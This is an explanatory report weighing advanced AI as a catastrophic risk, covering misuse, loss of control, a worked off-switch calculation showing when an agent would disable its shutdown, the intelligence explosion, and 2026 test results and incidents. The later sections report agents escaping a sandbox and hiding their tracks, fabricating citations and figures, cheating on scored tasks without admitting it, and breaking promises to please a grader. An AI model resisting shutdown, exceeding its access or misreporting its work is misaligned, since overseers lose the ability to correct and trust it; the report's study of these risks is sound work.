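# Whether advanced AI deserves attention as a catastrophic risk, and who should think about its consequences

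## The two questions and the terms they need

Advanced AI is artificial intelligence that can do most or all of the intellectual work people do. Some computer scientists, philosophers and officials think that building it could cause a worldwide catastrophe, perhaps even human extinction. Others find this implausible. The worry is about as old as computing. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) traces it back to Alan Turing, I. J. Good and Norbert Wiener. The report, a review of the evidence written with advice from experts from more than 30 countries and international organisations, finds that today's experts still disagree widely about how likely such a catastrophe is.

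People often confuse two decisions that depend on that disagreement. The first is whether the risk deserves anyone's time and money, and the second is who should provide them. A biologist can consistently believe that someone should study the dangers of AI and that it should not be her. It would be a mistake for her to conclude that AI poses no problem just because studying it is not her job.

Much of the public reasoning comes from a few organizations. GiveWell is an American nonprofit that researches which charities do the most good with a donation. In 2011 it started GiveWell Labs with Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, to look for promising causes of any kind. That project became Open Philanthropy in 2014, separated from GiveWell in 2017 and took the name Coefficient Giving in November 2025, according to Coefficient Giving's *Our History*.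 Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of GiveWell, wrote much of its early writing on AI. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), called the Singularity Institute until 2013, is a small nonprofit that set out to find the mathematics needed to make smarter-than-human AI safe. The Future of Humanity Institute, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom founded at Oxford in 2005 and which closed in 2024, studied threats to humanity's long-term future. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) is AI researchers' own scientific society, so it is an obvious place to look for what the profession thinks its duties are.

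### Worth attention without being likely

A risk combines the probability of a harm with its severity. A one in a hundred chance of a billion deaths has the same expected toll as ten million certain deaths, so a risk can be serious even when the harm is unlikely. In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, Bostrom (2013) gives the example of a cave that may or may not contain a hungry lion. Even if the cave is empty, it is unsafe for someone who has to decide whether to enter without knowing whether the lion is there.

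Bostrom adds that reassuring calculations can be wrong. In a hypothetical example, a study puts the chance of a disaster at one in a million, but there is a one in a thousand chance that the study contains a fatal error, in which case the true chance is one in a hundred. The possibility of error then adds one in a hundred thousand to the total, about ten times the study's own estimate.

This style of argument is easy to take too far. If every danger that nobody can quantify is given a minimum probability of one in a thousand, for example, then any danger with large enough stakes takes priority. Muehlhauser, Yudkowsky and Karnofsky (2014) discussed this in a recorded conversation; Luke Muehlhauser then ran MIRI and Eliezer Yudkowsky had co-founded it. Karnofsky was tired of hearing people defend donations to MIRI with "if there's even a chance". He thought it absurd to go from having no idea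 whether something will happen to assigning it a minimum probability. He likened the habit to Pascal's mugging, Yudkowsky's name for the trap in which a tiny probability of a gigantic payoff overrides everything else. Yudkowsky agreed that it was a trap, and said that he had coined the term as a warning and saw AI as a mainline possibility, with a probability of more than half. The two also agreed that high stakes alone do not determine where the next dollar should go, since that depends on how much others are already spending.

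So a risk worth attention needs some positive reason to think it could happen and some prospect that attention would help. It does not need to be probable. For *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, a 2015 "shallow investigation" (GiveWell's name for a brief study used to decide whether a cause merits a longer one), Open Philanthropy's staff looked for good arguments that the risks were not worth preparing for. They noted that this is a different claim from saying that the risks may never materialise.

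Probability still affects how much attention is due. In *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Karnofsky (2016) estimated at least a 10% chance of "transformative AI" within 20 years. The term means AI that changes the world as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. His estimate is for the arrival of the technology, not for a catastrophe. He wrote that without this belief, AI would probably still have been one of the funder's focus areas, but a lower priority.

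### Who is asking

A foundation, a researcher and a ministry can look at the same evidence and reasonably do different things. Karnofsky told MIRI that his job was "explicitly to be broad". He advised a philanthropist on many causes, and he thought he would do that job badly if he put everything into the option with the highest expected value. He still expected to put substantial money into speculative, far-future causes, alongside more ordinary good works. A foundation can also fund long shots, because one large success makes up for many failures. For that reason, Karnofsky's 2016 essay recommends asking what the most extreme scenarios are for any cause, including the unlikely ones.

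A researcher choosing a topic has one career and cannot spread it over ten causes. Karnofsky believed in specialisation and had no objection to people spending their lives on a single risk. He said that betting on one cause might suit many people whose work, unlike his, did not depend on breadth. A researcher's choice therefore depends a good deal on whether she in particular could make progress on some part of the problem.

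A ministry may be legally required to assess catastrophic risks. Under the U.S. Code's *Title 6—Domestic Security*, the Secretary of Homeland Security and the head of the federal emergency agency must coordinate an assessment of global catastrophic risk across more than a dozen departments and offices. Congress passed that law in December 2022. It requires a report every ten years, with estimates for the next 30 years, according to PolicyRisk's *§823 Report Required*. The statute's examples include threats from "emerging technologies" but do not mention AI by name. Officials must therefore examine emerging technologies, though they can still debate how much of their effort AI should get.

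### Catastrophic and existential risk

A *global catastrophic risk* is a risk of harm bad enough to set back humanity as a whole. The harm could range from a long halt in progress to the end of civilisation or extinction. A pandemic that killed a fifth of the world's people would be an example. An *existential risk* is a global catastrophic risk that could end humanity or permanently destroy its prospects.

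Writers differ on which borderline cases these terms cover. In an early post on Open Philanthropy's blog, Karnofsky counted as global catastrophic risks anything that could reverse, halt or substantially slow the worldwide rise in living standards. Bostrom, who introduced the term "existential risk" in 2002, applies it to extinction and also to futures in which people survive but humanity stagnates permanently, reaches technological maturity in an irreparably bad form, or reaches it and is later ruined. Congress limited the term to extinction, so a world regime that permanently blocked all progress would be an existential catastrophe under Bostrom's definition but not under American law.

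Karnofsky opened the 2014 conversation by saying that he was interested in global catastrophic risks and that a sharp line between the two classes did not matter much. He drew a curve of living standards and human power over nature that was flat for most of history and then rose steeply from the Industrial Revolution. He argued that because nobody quite knows why it rose, nobody can be confident that it would rise again after an unprecedented shock, so a collapse ought to be about as frightening as extinction.

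Yudkowsky replied that if the whole future has a value of one, an event with a 90% chance of cutting it off is 90 times as bad as an event with a 1% chance. Karnofsky accepted the calculation but questioned whether real risks differ by nearly that much. He drew pie charts for bioterrorism and climate change in which recoverable catastrophe filled nearly the whole pie and extinction was a sliver. Yudkowsky did not dispute the charts. They disagreed about AI, which Yudkowsky expected to break with everything before it, possibly transforming the planet overnight into something of little value.

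The choice of term therefore affects where AI ranks among the risks much more than whether it belongs on the list. Karnofsky had already listed AI, along with nuclear and biological weapons, as a technology that could make wars, terrorism and accidents more dangerous, though he thought the odds of anything on the list causing complete extinction within a century or so were quite low. Under the narrower standard, a risk matters much less if its realistic worst case is a disaster people would recover from. Muehlhauser complained that GiveWell was focusing its investigations on risks of that kind.

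The narrower standard usually comes with a moral premise. Bostrom quotes the philosopher Derek Parfit, who compared peace, a war that kills 99% of people and a war that kills everyone. Parfit thought the difference between the two wars was much greater than the difference between peace and the first war, because only the second war would prevent all future generations from existing. Bostrom calculates that if a billion people live on Earth at any time for a billion years, there will be at least 10<sup>16</sup> lives, so lowering the risk of extinction by a millionth of one percentage point is worth 100 million lives in expectation.

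Karnofsky would grant this only for the sake of argument. He compared the world to a dirty painting. He wanted the dirt (present suffering) cleaned off, but he was not sure that making the painting larger would keep adding to its value. When Yudkowsky asked what he would change if he adopted Bostrom's standard, Karnofsky said that he would lean further towards AI and the far future, though not by a huge amount. His doubt seems a good reason to prefer the wider term when asking whether AI deserves attention, because a person who cares only about people alive today can still ask whether AI is a global catastrophic risk.

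### The other terms

Whether an AI counts as *advanced* depends on what it can do. A single system that could do the desk work of most professions, including tax accounting and research chemistry, would qualify. Bengio and colleagues use "artificial general intelligence" for nearly the same thing.

*Transformative AI* is a matter of effect. Karnofsky's detailed definition has three alternatives, any of which is enough:

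- AI that could do everything human scientists do, unaided, in developing a technology that drives a change on the scale of the industrial revolution;
- AI that could do the work behind most of the world's full-time jobs in 2016, or more than half of its wages, at a cost similar to that of human workers;
- a technology with AI at its core, such as surveillance or autonomous weapons, that drives such a change itself.

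A system that designed experiments well enough to multiply the pace of science might be transformative while being useless at most other things.

An *agent* chooses and carries out actions towards a goal, whereas a tool only answers or advises. Software that lists flights is a tool, but it would be an agent if it also picked one, booked it and paid. In 2015, Open Philanthropy described an agent as identifying possible actions, using a model of the world to estimate what each would lead to, scoring the results and taking a high-scoring action. The distinction mattered to its staff because they thought that people could lose control only of an agent, and that powerful tools might come first.

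*Misuse* is the deliberate use of AI to cause harm, such as when a government uses software to search private messages for dissidents. The software may work as its user wants. *Misalignment* is a mismatch between what an AI system pursues and what its makers or users want. Bengio and colleagues describe a harmless example in which researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that was always in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot.

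*Loss of control* is a situation in which AI systems act against human interests and people can no longer correct or stop them. A small example would be an agent that copied itself to servers its owners could not reach and kept running there against their wishes. Misalignment makes loss of control more likely but is not the same thing. The coin-collecting agent was misaligned, yet its makers could switch it off at any time.

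People use "loss of control" loosely. An AI policy practitioner interviewed for *Signals in the Noise* (2026) complained of a "very wide spectrum" of meanings, and the loosest of these includes a chatbot getting round one of its safeguards. The same paper describes a scale from Apollo Research, which tests AI systems. "Deviation" is harm below the level of a national emergency, "bounded" loss of control is severe and hard to contain, and "strict" loss of control is permanent and as severe as possible. A global catastrophe would have to come from one of the last two grades. Loss of control can also happen passively, when people rely on AI for so many decisions that they lose control without any system resisting them.

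### What AI can do in December 2026

In 2015 Open Philanthropy's staff thought the largest risks were probably at least a couple of decades away. AI systems now work as agents on long programming tasks and help to build their successors. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, a study for the testing nonprofit METR, find that the abilities most relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure. In METR's earlier results, the length of task that the best models can complete doubled every four months, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), and the new test suite adds far longer tasks. The models are weaker at tasks that need judgement. When METR had them design new tests of AI, its researchers found none of the tests useful, and the models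 were worse than people at grading philosophical arguments. METR also spent August to October examining internal data at Anthropic, a frontier developer (a company that trains the most capable models). It concluded that Anthropic now improves its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI accounts for roughly 80% of the speed-up, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). Anthropic's researchers still use the models mostly as assistants. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, objects that data from inside OpenAI and Google show AI managing much shorter tasks in messy real work than the benchmarks imply, and that the gap is growing. That is a serious objection to forecasts that extend the benchmark curves, but AI has still changed since 2015,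 because agents are now in daily use at the companies that make them. The agents' weak judgement still keeps them short of advanced AI in the full sense.

To assess the risk, we first describe how AI could cause a catastrophe and check those routes against the behaviour of real systems. We then estimate a probability and decide how much weight to give experts who are not worried. Next, we compare AI with other catastrophic risks and consider whether the benefits of acting early outweigh the drawbacks. Finally, we decide who is responsible for doing the work.

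## How advanced AI could cause a catastrophe

AI could cause a catastrophe in at least three ways. People could use it to do enormous harm. An AI agent could pursue a goal nobody wanted and escape correction. Or people could hand over so many decisions to AI that they lose control without any system taking it from them. Each route depends on several premises, and it helps to list them because most objections apply to only one.

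### Misuse

The misuse route needs three premises:

1. AI gives some person or group the ability to do harm on a global scale.
2. Someone with that ability is willing to use it.
3. Nobody stops them, and nobody contains the harm afterwards.

The easiest part to establish is that some people would be willing to cause a catastrophe. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) gives the example of Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult that released poison in the Tokyo subway in 1995 in the hope of bringing about the end of the world. The attack killed 13 people and seriously injured 5,800. The cult wanted to cause a global catastrophe but lacked the means, so the question is how much AI would help such groups acquire them.

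Hendrycks and colleagues think AI could greatly increase the risk from biological and chemical weapons. They cite an estimate that 30,000 people can already create new pathogens, and they expect AI assistants to multiply that number, and the risk, many times over. They also describe a 2022 experiment in which researchers changed a drug-design AI system to reward toxicity instead of penalising it. Within six hours it generated 40,000 candidate chemical weapons. Someone would still have to make and release those chemicals, which, unlike pathogens, do not spread from person to person. The omicron variant of COVID-19, for example, infected half of Europe within about 100 days of its discovery.

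The risk may not grow in proportion to the number of people who know how to carry out an attack. Expert advice will help would-be attackers less if most of them fail because they lack equipment, patience or secrecy.

A government or a small group could also use AI to gain decisive power over everyone else. In 2015, Open Philanthropy's staff thought that superhuman ability in strategy, hacking and persuasion could be a powerful tool for a state, and that a country expecting a rival to develop this ability first might upset the balance of nuclear deterrence. Dario Amodei, then a scientific adviser to Open Philanthropy, suggested that this might be among the most serious and least studied risks of advanced AI. Hendrycks and colleagues add that rulers could use AI surveillance and censorship to hold power permanently. Rulers have always needed soldiers, police and clerks, who can refuse orders,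 and AI that did their jobs would remove that check. To gain decisive power this way, the group would also need a lead so large that its rivals could neither catch up nor combine against it.

Solving misalignment would not prevent misuse, because a misused AI can work just as its user wants. It might even give an attacker a more dependable weapon.

### Loss of control

For people to lose control of a misaligned agent, four things have to go wrong:

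1. Developers specify the agent's goal imperfectly, or the agent learns it imperfectly in training.
2. The agent pursues that goal in the wider world.
3. Resources and continued operation help with the goal, so the agent acts to secure them.
4. The agent's abilities outrun people's ability to notice the problem and correct it.

Imperfect goals are common even without AI. If a delivery company rewards its managers for receiving few complaints, the managers may make it hard to complain. In 2015, Open Philanthropy's staff had the impression that machine learning had progressed much more on acquiring knowledge than on acquiring suitable goals.

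Philosophers call the third premise *instrumental convergence*. Whether an agent's final aim is to cure malaria or to sell shoes, it can pursue that aim better with more money and computing power, and it cannot pursue it at all if someone switches it off. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) adds that self-improvement would help almost any such agent.

Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* gives two well-known illustrations. In one, an AI managing a factory has the final goal of making as many paperclips as possible. It converts first the Earth and then growing parts of the universe into paperclips. In the other, an AI has the goal of evaluating the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers. It turns the Solar System, including the atoms in the bodies of the people who wanted the answer, into computing hardware. The Riemann example is more instructive because the goal sounds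 modest and has a definite end, yet more hardware always helps.

Open Philanthropy's staff thought neither story was likely to happen as told, but saw both as illustrations of an agent faithfully pursuing a badly chosen goal. Such an AI need not misunderstand its makers or wish them harm. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley and co-author of a leading AI textbook, complained that many critics missed this point and argued instead against the idea of conscious machines with negative emotions.

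A truly intelligent machine would probably realise that nobody wants a planet of paperclips, but knowing what people want is different from acting on it. Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, mentions the suggestion that more intelligent agents would also reason better about morality, which would help only if they had a suitable moral motivation to begin with. A better reason to doubt that an agent would cause a catastrophe is that, if its goal is a high score, it could tamper with the score and leave the world alone. Open Philanthropy's staff listed this as one way a badly designed agent might not be a global danger.

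### The off switch

An agent might resist being corrected because being switched off would stop it from finishing its task. Suppose finishing is worth 100 to the agent, not finishing is worth 0, and there is a 20% chance that someone will switch it off first. Leaving the switch alone then has an expected value of 80. If disabling the switch guarantees that the agent finishes but reduces that value by 5, disabling it has an expected value of 95, so an agent that maximizes expected value would disable it.

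- If the agent leaves the switch alone, it can expect 0.8 × 100 = 80.
- If it disables the switch, it gets 100 − 5 = 95.

An agent that chooses the option with the higher expected value disables the switch. It doesn't need to be programmed to fear death, and the result would be the same for any task worth 100. With these numbers, disabling the switch is the better option whenever the chance of a shutdown is above 5%. The developers could penalise tampering so that it subtracts more than 20 instead of 5. That would work here, but the same penalty would be too small for a task worth 1,000.

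Russell proposes making the agent unsure of its goal, so that it treats what people do as evidence of what they want. Suppose the agent now thinks the task has an 80% chance of being worth 100 and a 20% chance of being harmful and worth −200. It also believes its operator can tell the difference and will switch it off only if the task is harmful.

- If the agent leaves the switch alone, it can still expect 80, because the operator prevents the harm.
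- If it disables the switch, it can expect 0.8 × 100 − 0.2 × 200 − 5 = 35.

The chance of a shutdown is still 20%, but the agent now does better by leaving the switch alone, because a shutdown would give it information.

This depends on the agent trusting its operator. If it believed that more than three quarters of shutdowns would be mistakes, it would again do better by disabling the switch, and that belief could be correct if the operator were careless. The agent's uncertainty also shrinks as it learns. If it becomes confident in a wrong goal, it is back to comparing 80 with 95. Today's developers train their systems on data instead of writing down a goal, so they have no obvious place to insert the right kind of doubt. Researchers would need to test whether real models behave like the agent in the example.

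### Tools and agents

Karnofsky doubted that advanced AI would be an agent. In 2011 he argued about this by phone and email with Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype and a major donor to MIRI. Karnofsky imagined an extremely intelligent program that worked like Google Maps, which plans a route but does not drive the car (Karnofsky and Tallinn 2011). The user would type in a goal, and the program would predict what each possible action would lead to, score the outcomes and display the best plan. The user could then follow, change or ignore the plan.

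Karnofsky made the distinction more exact in his 2012 critique of MIRI, in a part reposted as *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 2*. He argued that a tool and an agent make the same calculation and differ only in what they do with the result. If programmers can separate the calculation from the action, they can leave the action out. *Tools versus agents*, a reply to Karnofsky, shows why that might matter with the example of an AI asked to prevent human suffering. The AI might come up with two plans, killing everyone and curing every disease. If it only displays its plans, a person can reject the first.

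Tallinn replied that anyone could turn the tool into an agent by adding a short program that repeatedly asked it for the best next action and then carried it out. Karnofsky conceded that this was probably true. Tallinn also expected rival groups to cut the time their systems spent waiting for a human. Karnofsky thought a sensible owner would not take the risk, since the tool could already design superweapons without acting on its own. This answer makes misuse look worse, and Karnofsky himself said he would worry more about a person using such a tool to gain control of the world than about the tool running out of control.

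Yudkowsky answered for MIRI in *Reply to Holden on ‘Tool AI’*, arguing that a tool AI would be hard to make safe even if it only gave advice. It could not examine every possible action, so its designers would have to decide how it searched, which would affect the plans it found. People would also be unable to check many of its answers. If it recommended a DNA sequence for a protein that cures cancer, biologists might be unable to confirm that the protein would fold as predicted.

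Rewarding the tool for accurate predictions would not be enough either. In an example Yudkowsky borrowed from a commenter, a patient asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease. The tool tells him that he will certainly die soon. He loses hope and dies, so the prediction comes true and the disease is gone at no cost.

Yudkowsky also denied that software normally waits for approval. Computers reallocate memory without their owners' approval, and trading programs place orders in microseconds. A systems administrator who commented on *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, the full critique, described the same pattern in his job. He would write a program that answered a question and, once it was reliable, let it act with as little human input as possible.

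The spread of agents since then has settled part of the dispute, because it is no longer plausible that people will decline to build them. Karnofsky was right that useful tools would come first, since chatbots that mostly answered questions preceded today's agents. But developers then gave the same kind of model the ability to run programs and use websites, which their customers wanted.

It is still unclear whether these agents have the kind of goal that the off-switch calculation assumes. An agent that spends a day fixing software and then stops does more on its own than Karnofsky's tool, but it is very different from Bostrom's paperclip maker, which pursues one goal without limit.

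### Intelligence and power

A misaligned agent that resisted correction would still need the means to succeed, and Open Philanthropy's staff argued that intelligence could provide them. People dominate other species, probably because of their intellectual advantages. Evolution had relatively little time to produce the difference between people and their hominid ancestors, so that difference may be small on some absolute scale, even though its effects were enormous.

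The comparison is weaker than it looks because people gained their power together, over thousands of years, by passing on tools and knowledge. One clever human alone on the savannah would have had little power. Karnofsky pointed out to Tallinn that a program able only to send data over the internet might accomplish less than a well-funded, able-bodied person, although he thought a superhuman AI would probably find a way to overpower people. Thorstad also asks why anyone should attribute "godlike powers" to an agent merely because it is far more intelligent than the average human.

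However, an AI system could build on the knowledge people have already accumulated, run many copies of itself, and hire people if it had money. Its power would depend heavily on the access its owners gave it. An agent that runs a company's servers and bank accounts is much better placed to cause a catastrophe than one that can only read the company's calendar. The objection is therefore a reason to think loss of control is less likely for agents with narrow access, but it is much weaker if owners keep widening that access.

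### The intelligence explosion

People would have the least time to correct an agent if its abilities grew suddenly. I. J. Good made the classic argument that this could happen in 1965. *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1966) defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Good argued that because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design better machines. Those could design still better ones, and the resulting "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind.

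Good was hopeful about this, and opened the paper by claiming that human survival depended on building the machine early. But he had already written in *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata* (Good, 1959) that the explosion could lead to utopia or to extermination, and that the important thing was to give the machines the aim of serving people. Good (1962) also noted that a selfish machine might not want to design its own replacement, and suggested letting it improve itself instead.

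The weak point in the argument for an intelligence explosion is that each new machine might be only slightly better than the last. In *The Singularity May Never Be Near* (2016), the computer scientist Toby Walsh shows how improvement could go on forever without an explosion. If the first improvement adds half of the system's original intelligence and each later one adds half as much as the one before, the total never exceeds twice the original.

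The philosopher David Chalmers tried to close this gap by proposing that increases in intelligence always bring proportionate increases in the ability to design intelligent systems. As evidence, he cited Turing, who designed a computer while the average person designed nothing important, even though Turing's abilities were not so far above average. Thorstad replies that a single case from the earliest days of computing, when the easy discoveries were still available, cannot show that progress would stay as fast through many rounds of self-improvement.

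Thorstad also gives positive reasons to expect a slowdown:

- Good ideas get harder to find. A billion dollars of research yielded more than 40 approved drugs in the 1950s and fewer than one in the 2000s, after adjusting for inflation.
- One slow component can hold back a whole process. If nine tenths of an algorithm's work becomes instantaneous and the rest stays as it was, the algorithm runs only ten times faster.
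- Hardware runs into physical limits. The smallest transistors are only about ten times as wide as an atom.
- Exponential growth in computing power has produced at best linear gains on measures such as chess ratings and weather prediction.

These matter because intelligence explosion theorists describe such extreme growth. In one of Bostrom's models, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, is a thousand times greater by 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18 months. Thorstad compares this with a 1960 model in which the world's population becomes infinite by 2026.

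Thorstad challenged defenders of the intelligence explosion to name a plausible measure of performance that grows exponentially. METR's measure of the length of tasks AI can complete is now a candidate, since it has doubled every few months. This weakens his claim about linear gains but only partly answers his challenge, because task length is not the same as intelligence and a constant doubling time is not an explosion. Developers also kept adding computing power, and by one estimate better software accounts for only 46% of the growth.

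*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) uses these data to test whether AI research could speed itself up with a fixed supply of computing power and human researchers. For this to happen, AI must take over the remaining human research tasks quickly enough, or those tasks will hold up the rest of the research. It must also do more research with each unit of computing power, or developers will be spreading the same amount of machine labour over more tasks. Both kinds of progress must outpace the growing difficulty of finding new ideas.

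For each condition Tadepalli calculates a rate of return, which has to be greater than one:

- The return on efficiency is the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort, or 0.92 / 0.86 = 1.07. Doubling the total research effort makes AI about 2.1 times as efficient, just over the factor of two needed to keep the process going.
- The return on capability is 3.45, comfortably above one.

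Because the data are poor, Tadepalli also ran 200,000 simulations with different plausible values. Both conditions held in 49% of them, though he warns that this is not the probability of an explosion. When the process failed, it was usually because efficiency grew too slowly. The model leaves out the computing power needed for training and experiments, which could slow progress further. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) is more optimistic about such bottlenecks and argues that, with enormously more cognitive labour, even fields that depend on physical experiments could often make dramatic progress.

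Thorstad seems right that nobody has shown that an intelligence explosion will happen, but his arguments don't rule one out. If AI agents improved as slowly as chess programs, which took decades to go from competing with the top few tens of thousands of players to beating everyone, developers would have many chances to find a fault. They could still miss one, or notice it only after they had come to depend on an agent.

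### Gradual handover

Gradual handover depends on premises of its own:

1. Organisations give decisions to AI systems because the systems are faster, cheaper or better than their staff.
2. People can no longer follow how the systems reach those decisions.
3. The combined effect goes badly against people's interests.
4. Taking the decisions back is too difficult or too costly.

Open Philanthropy gave the example of the Flash Crash of 2010, when American share prices plunged and recovered within minutes amid heavy automated trading. Jacob Steinhardt, a Stanford doctoral student who advised the funder, feared that people might lose the ability to understand or intervene in such systems as they grew more complex. If the systems also ran parts of the government or the economy, losing that ability could mean a loss of sovereignty. People kept control of the exchanges during the Flash Crash, so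 it shows only that delegating decisions to automated systems can produce results nobody chose.

Competition could make it harder for people to keep control of AI. Hendrycks and colleagues worry that armies will automate their responses for fear of being slower than their rivals, and that an accident could then escalate before anyone has time to intervene. Companies face similar pressure to replace their workers with AI. A bank that lets AI approve its loans can hire loan officers again next year, but a country that had run its tax office and power grid on AI for 20 years might find that everyone who knew the work had retired.

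AI could cause a catastrophe even without acting on its own. A commenter on Karnofsky's critique pointed out that people might follow an AI tool's complicated plans without understanding what the plans were for. Requiring a person to approve every step would then provide little protection.

The least certain premise is that the combined effect would be catastrophic. People already depend on institutions they do not understand, often to their benefit. A global disaster would require systems in many organisations to fail together or drift in the same harmful direction. That is a large assumption, though it is easier to imagine if most of those systems run on a few companies' models.

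### AI as a normal technology

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the Princeton computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor reject the view of AI as something like a separate species, highly autonomous and potentially superintelligent. They compare AI to electricity and the internet, which changed the world but were still "normal" in their sense. They use "normal technology" as a description of current AI, a prediction about the foreseeable future and a recommendation for how to treat AI.

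Their prediction is based on how technologies spread. Narayanan, in slides also titled *AI as Normal Technology*, distinguishes inventing a method from building products, their early adoption, and the longer process of adapting to them. A language model is an invention and a code editor built around it is a product, so tests of the model do not show whether the editor is useful.

Unreliability is one reason for the gap. According to the Berkman Klein Center (2026), Kapoor, Narayanan and their co-authors propose measuring agents' reliability separately from their accuracy, because reliability has lagged behind. A hospital might reject an agent that is right 95% of the time if nobody can predict when it will be wrong.

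If organisations are this cautious, handover will be slow and people will have time to notice problems. Misaligned agents would also take longer to get the wide access that makes them dangerous. But attackers and the companies that build AI can use agents without waiting for organisations such as hospitals to adopt them. If AI companies use their own agents for research, AI research could speed up while the rest of the economy changes slowly.

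Narayanan and Kapoor's view allows for AI to keep improving. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, they told readers who had adopted the view because one model, GPT-5, disappointed them that they might have misunderstood it. A critic replies in *Is AI as Normal Technology a misnomer* that "normal" is the wrong word if the view allows for AI that could, within a few decades, replace people in much of what they do. This objection seems fair, and it leaves a disagreement largely about pace, which greatly affects whether people can correct their mistakes in time.

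The table shows how much of each route survives if the objection in the left-hand column is correct.

| If this is true | Misuse | Loss of control | Gradual handover |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI remains a tool | Survives, since an attacker can use a tool | Fails | Partly survives, since people can follow advice they do not understand |
| Intelligence brings little power | Weaker, especially for a group seeking decisive power | Much weaker | Survives, since people supply the power |
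| Capability grows slowly | Survives, but defenders have more time | Weaker, since developers have more chances to correct faults | Survives |
| AI spreads gradually | Mostly survives, since an attacker can move first | Weaker outside the companies that build AI | Slower and easier to reverse |

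## What tests and incidents show about present AI systems

Researchers can now check several of these premises against real systems by watching what agents do in staged tests and in daily use, and by measuring how much a model could help an attacker. No experiment can yet show whether gradually handing decisions over to AI would end badly, so the evidence is mostly about loss of control and misuse.

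### Agents that break the rules

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing escaped a secure environment and hacked into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. They tried to cover their tracks, according to Bensinger (2026) in *OpenAI launches Astra, its most advanced AI model yet*. The commentary *Anthropic has some alignment problems* reports three occasions on which one of Anthropic's Claude models began hacking outside systems during a test.

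On 20 September, another OpenAI agent, which was supposed to work offline, reached a public chatbot during training. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert after 15 minutes, but the run went on for about two and a half hours before the company stopped it, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*. That was soon enough for an agent talking to a chatbot, but it would be a long time if the agent were attacking a hospital's network.

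Most known incidents are smaller. Engadget's *OpenAI reveals more instances of concerning AI model behaviors during testing* describes an agent that had to list large lakes and cite a web page for its answer. It found the right lakes but could not produce the citation, so it put its own answer online and cited that. Another model could not find earnings figures for a California county, so it made them up and presented them as coming from a legitimate source.

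Incidents show that a behaviour happens, but tests are needed to estimate how often. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) gave models hacking exercises with explicit limits, counted any banned or out-of-scope shortcut as cheating, and found that every model cheated. In 475 runs each, the rate was 14.1% for OpenAI's GPT-5.4, 12.6% for its later GPT-5.6 Sol and 9.1% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, according to The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*. CyberScoop reports that the models failed to acknowledge the cheating, and less than half admitted it was wrong when a user challenged them. More capable models were no more likely to cheat, and the researchers suspect that training methods are the cause. Even at a constant rate, cheating could become more dangerous over time, because more capable agents can do more damage.

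The widest comparison is the Frontier Hazard Tracker, which the security company Gray Swan launched on 1 December (Gray Swan, 2026). One of its 17 benchmarks measures "reward hacking", or exploiting a flaw in how a task is scored instead of doing the task. TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* reports that, across 25 scenarios, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of cases and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in 4.1%. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* gives rates of 50.9% for xAI's Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. Gray Swan pays for these public tests itself but also does private evaluations for AI companies.

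Gray Swan thinks the cheating rate should be very close to zero, because agents get many chances to cheat every day. An agent that got 500 chances would cheat about four times at the lowest rate and 314 times at the highest. The large gap between these rates is mildly encouraging, since it suggests that developers can reduce cheating a lot if they try.

These results are good evidence that agents often learn their goals imperfectly, but weaker evidence that agents seek resources or resist being switched off. An agent that invents a citation is taking a shortcut to finish its task, and it has no obvious use for power. The Hugging Face break-in is more worrying because the agents used systems that nobody had given them access to.

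### Pleasing the grader

Developers train agents partly by reinforcement learning, in which an automated grader scores the model's attempts and training strengthens the behavior that scored well. A model might learn to do what its developers want, or it might learn to do whatever the grader rewards. The two models behave identically as long as the grader rewards what the developers want.

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, found a way to tell them apart. They took versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points in a training run that included no safety training. The main experiment had three steps:

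1. They made two copies of a version and trained each on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and internal memos. One copy learned that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty. The other copy learned the reverse.
2. They gave both copies a programming task in which the model had to promise a supervisor that it would not use a certain tool. It could then keep the promise or break it to finish the task.
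3. They compared how often each copy broke its promise.

With a version from late in training, the copy that thought the grader rewarded finishing the task broke its promise 87% of the time, compared with 9% for the copy that thought the grader rewarded honesty. With an early version, the figures were 40% and 24%, so the gap grew from 16 percentage points to 78 during training. A second test, in which the model could falsify a report, gave a similar pattern.

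The researchers also ran the experiment with harmless style choices, such as whether to use single or double quotation marks. Across 14 sets of programming tasks, later versions of the models sided more often with the grader against users, the company's leadership and even an invented EU law. The results changed much less between versions when the documents set two of the other authorities against each other. This makes it unlikely that later versions were simply better at absorbing documents.

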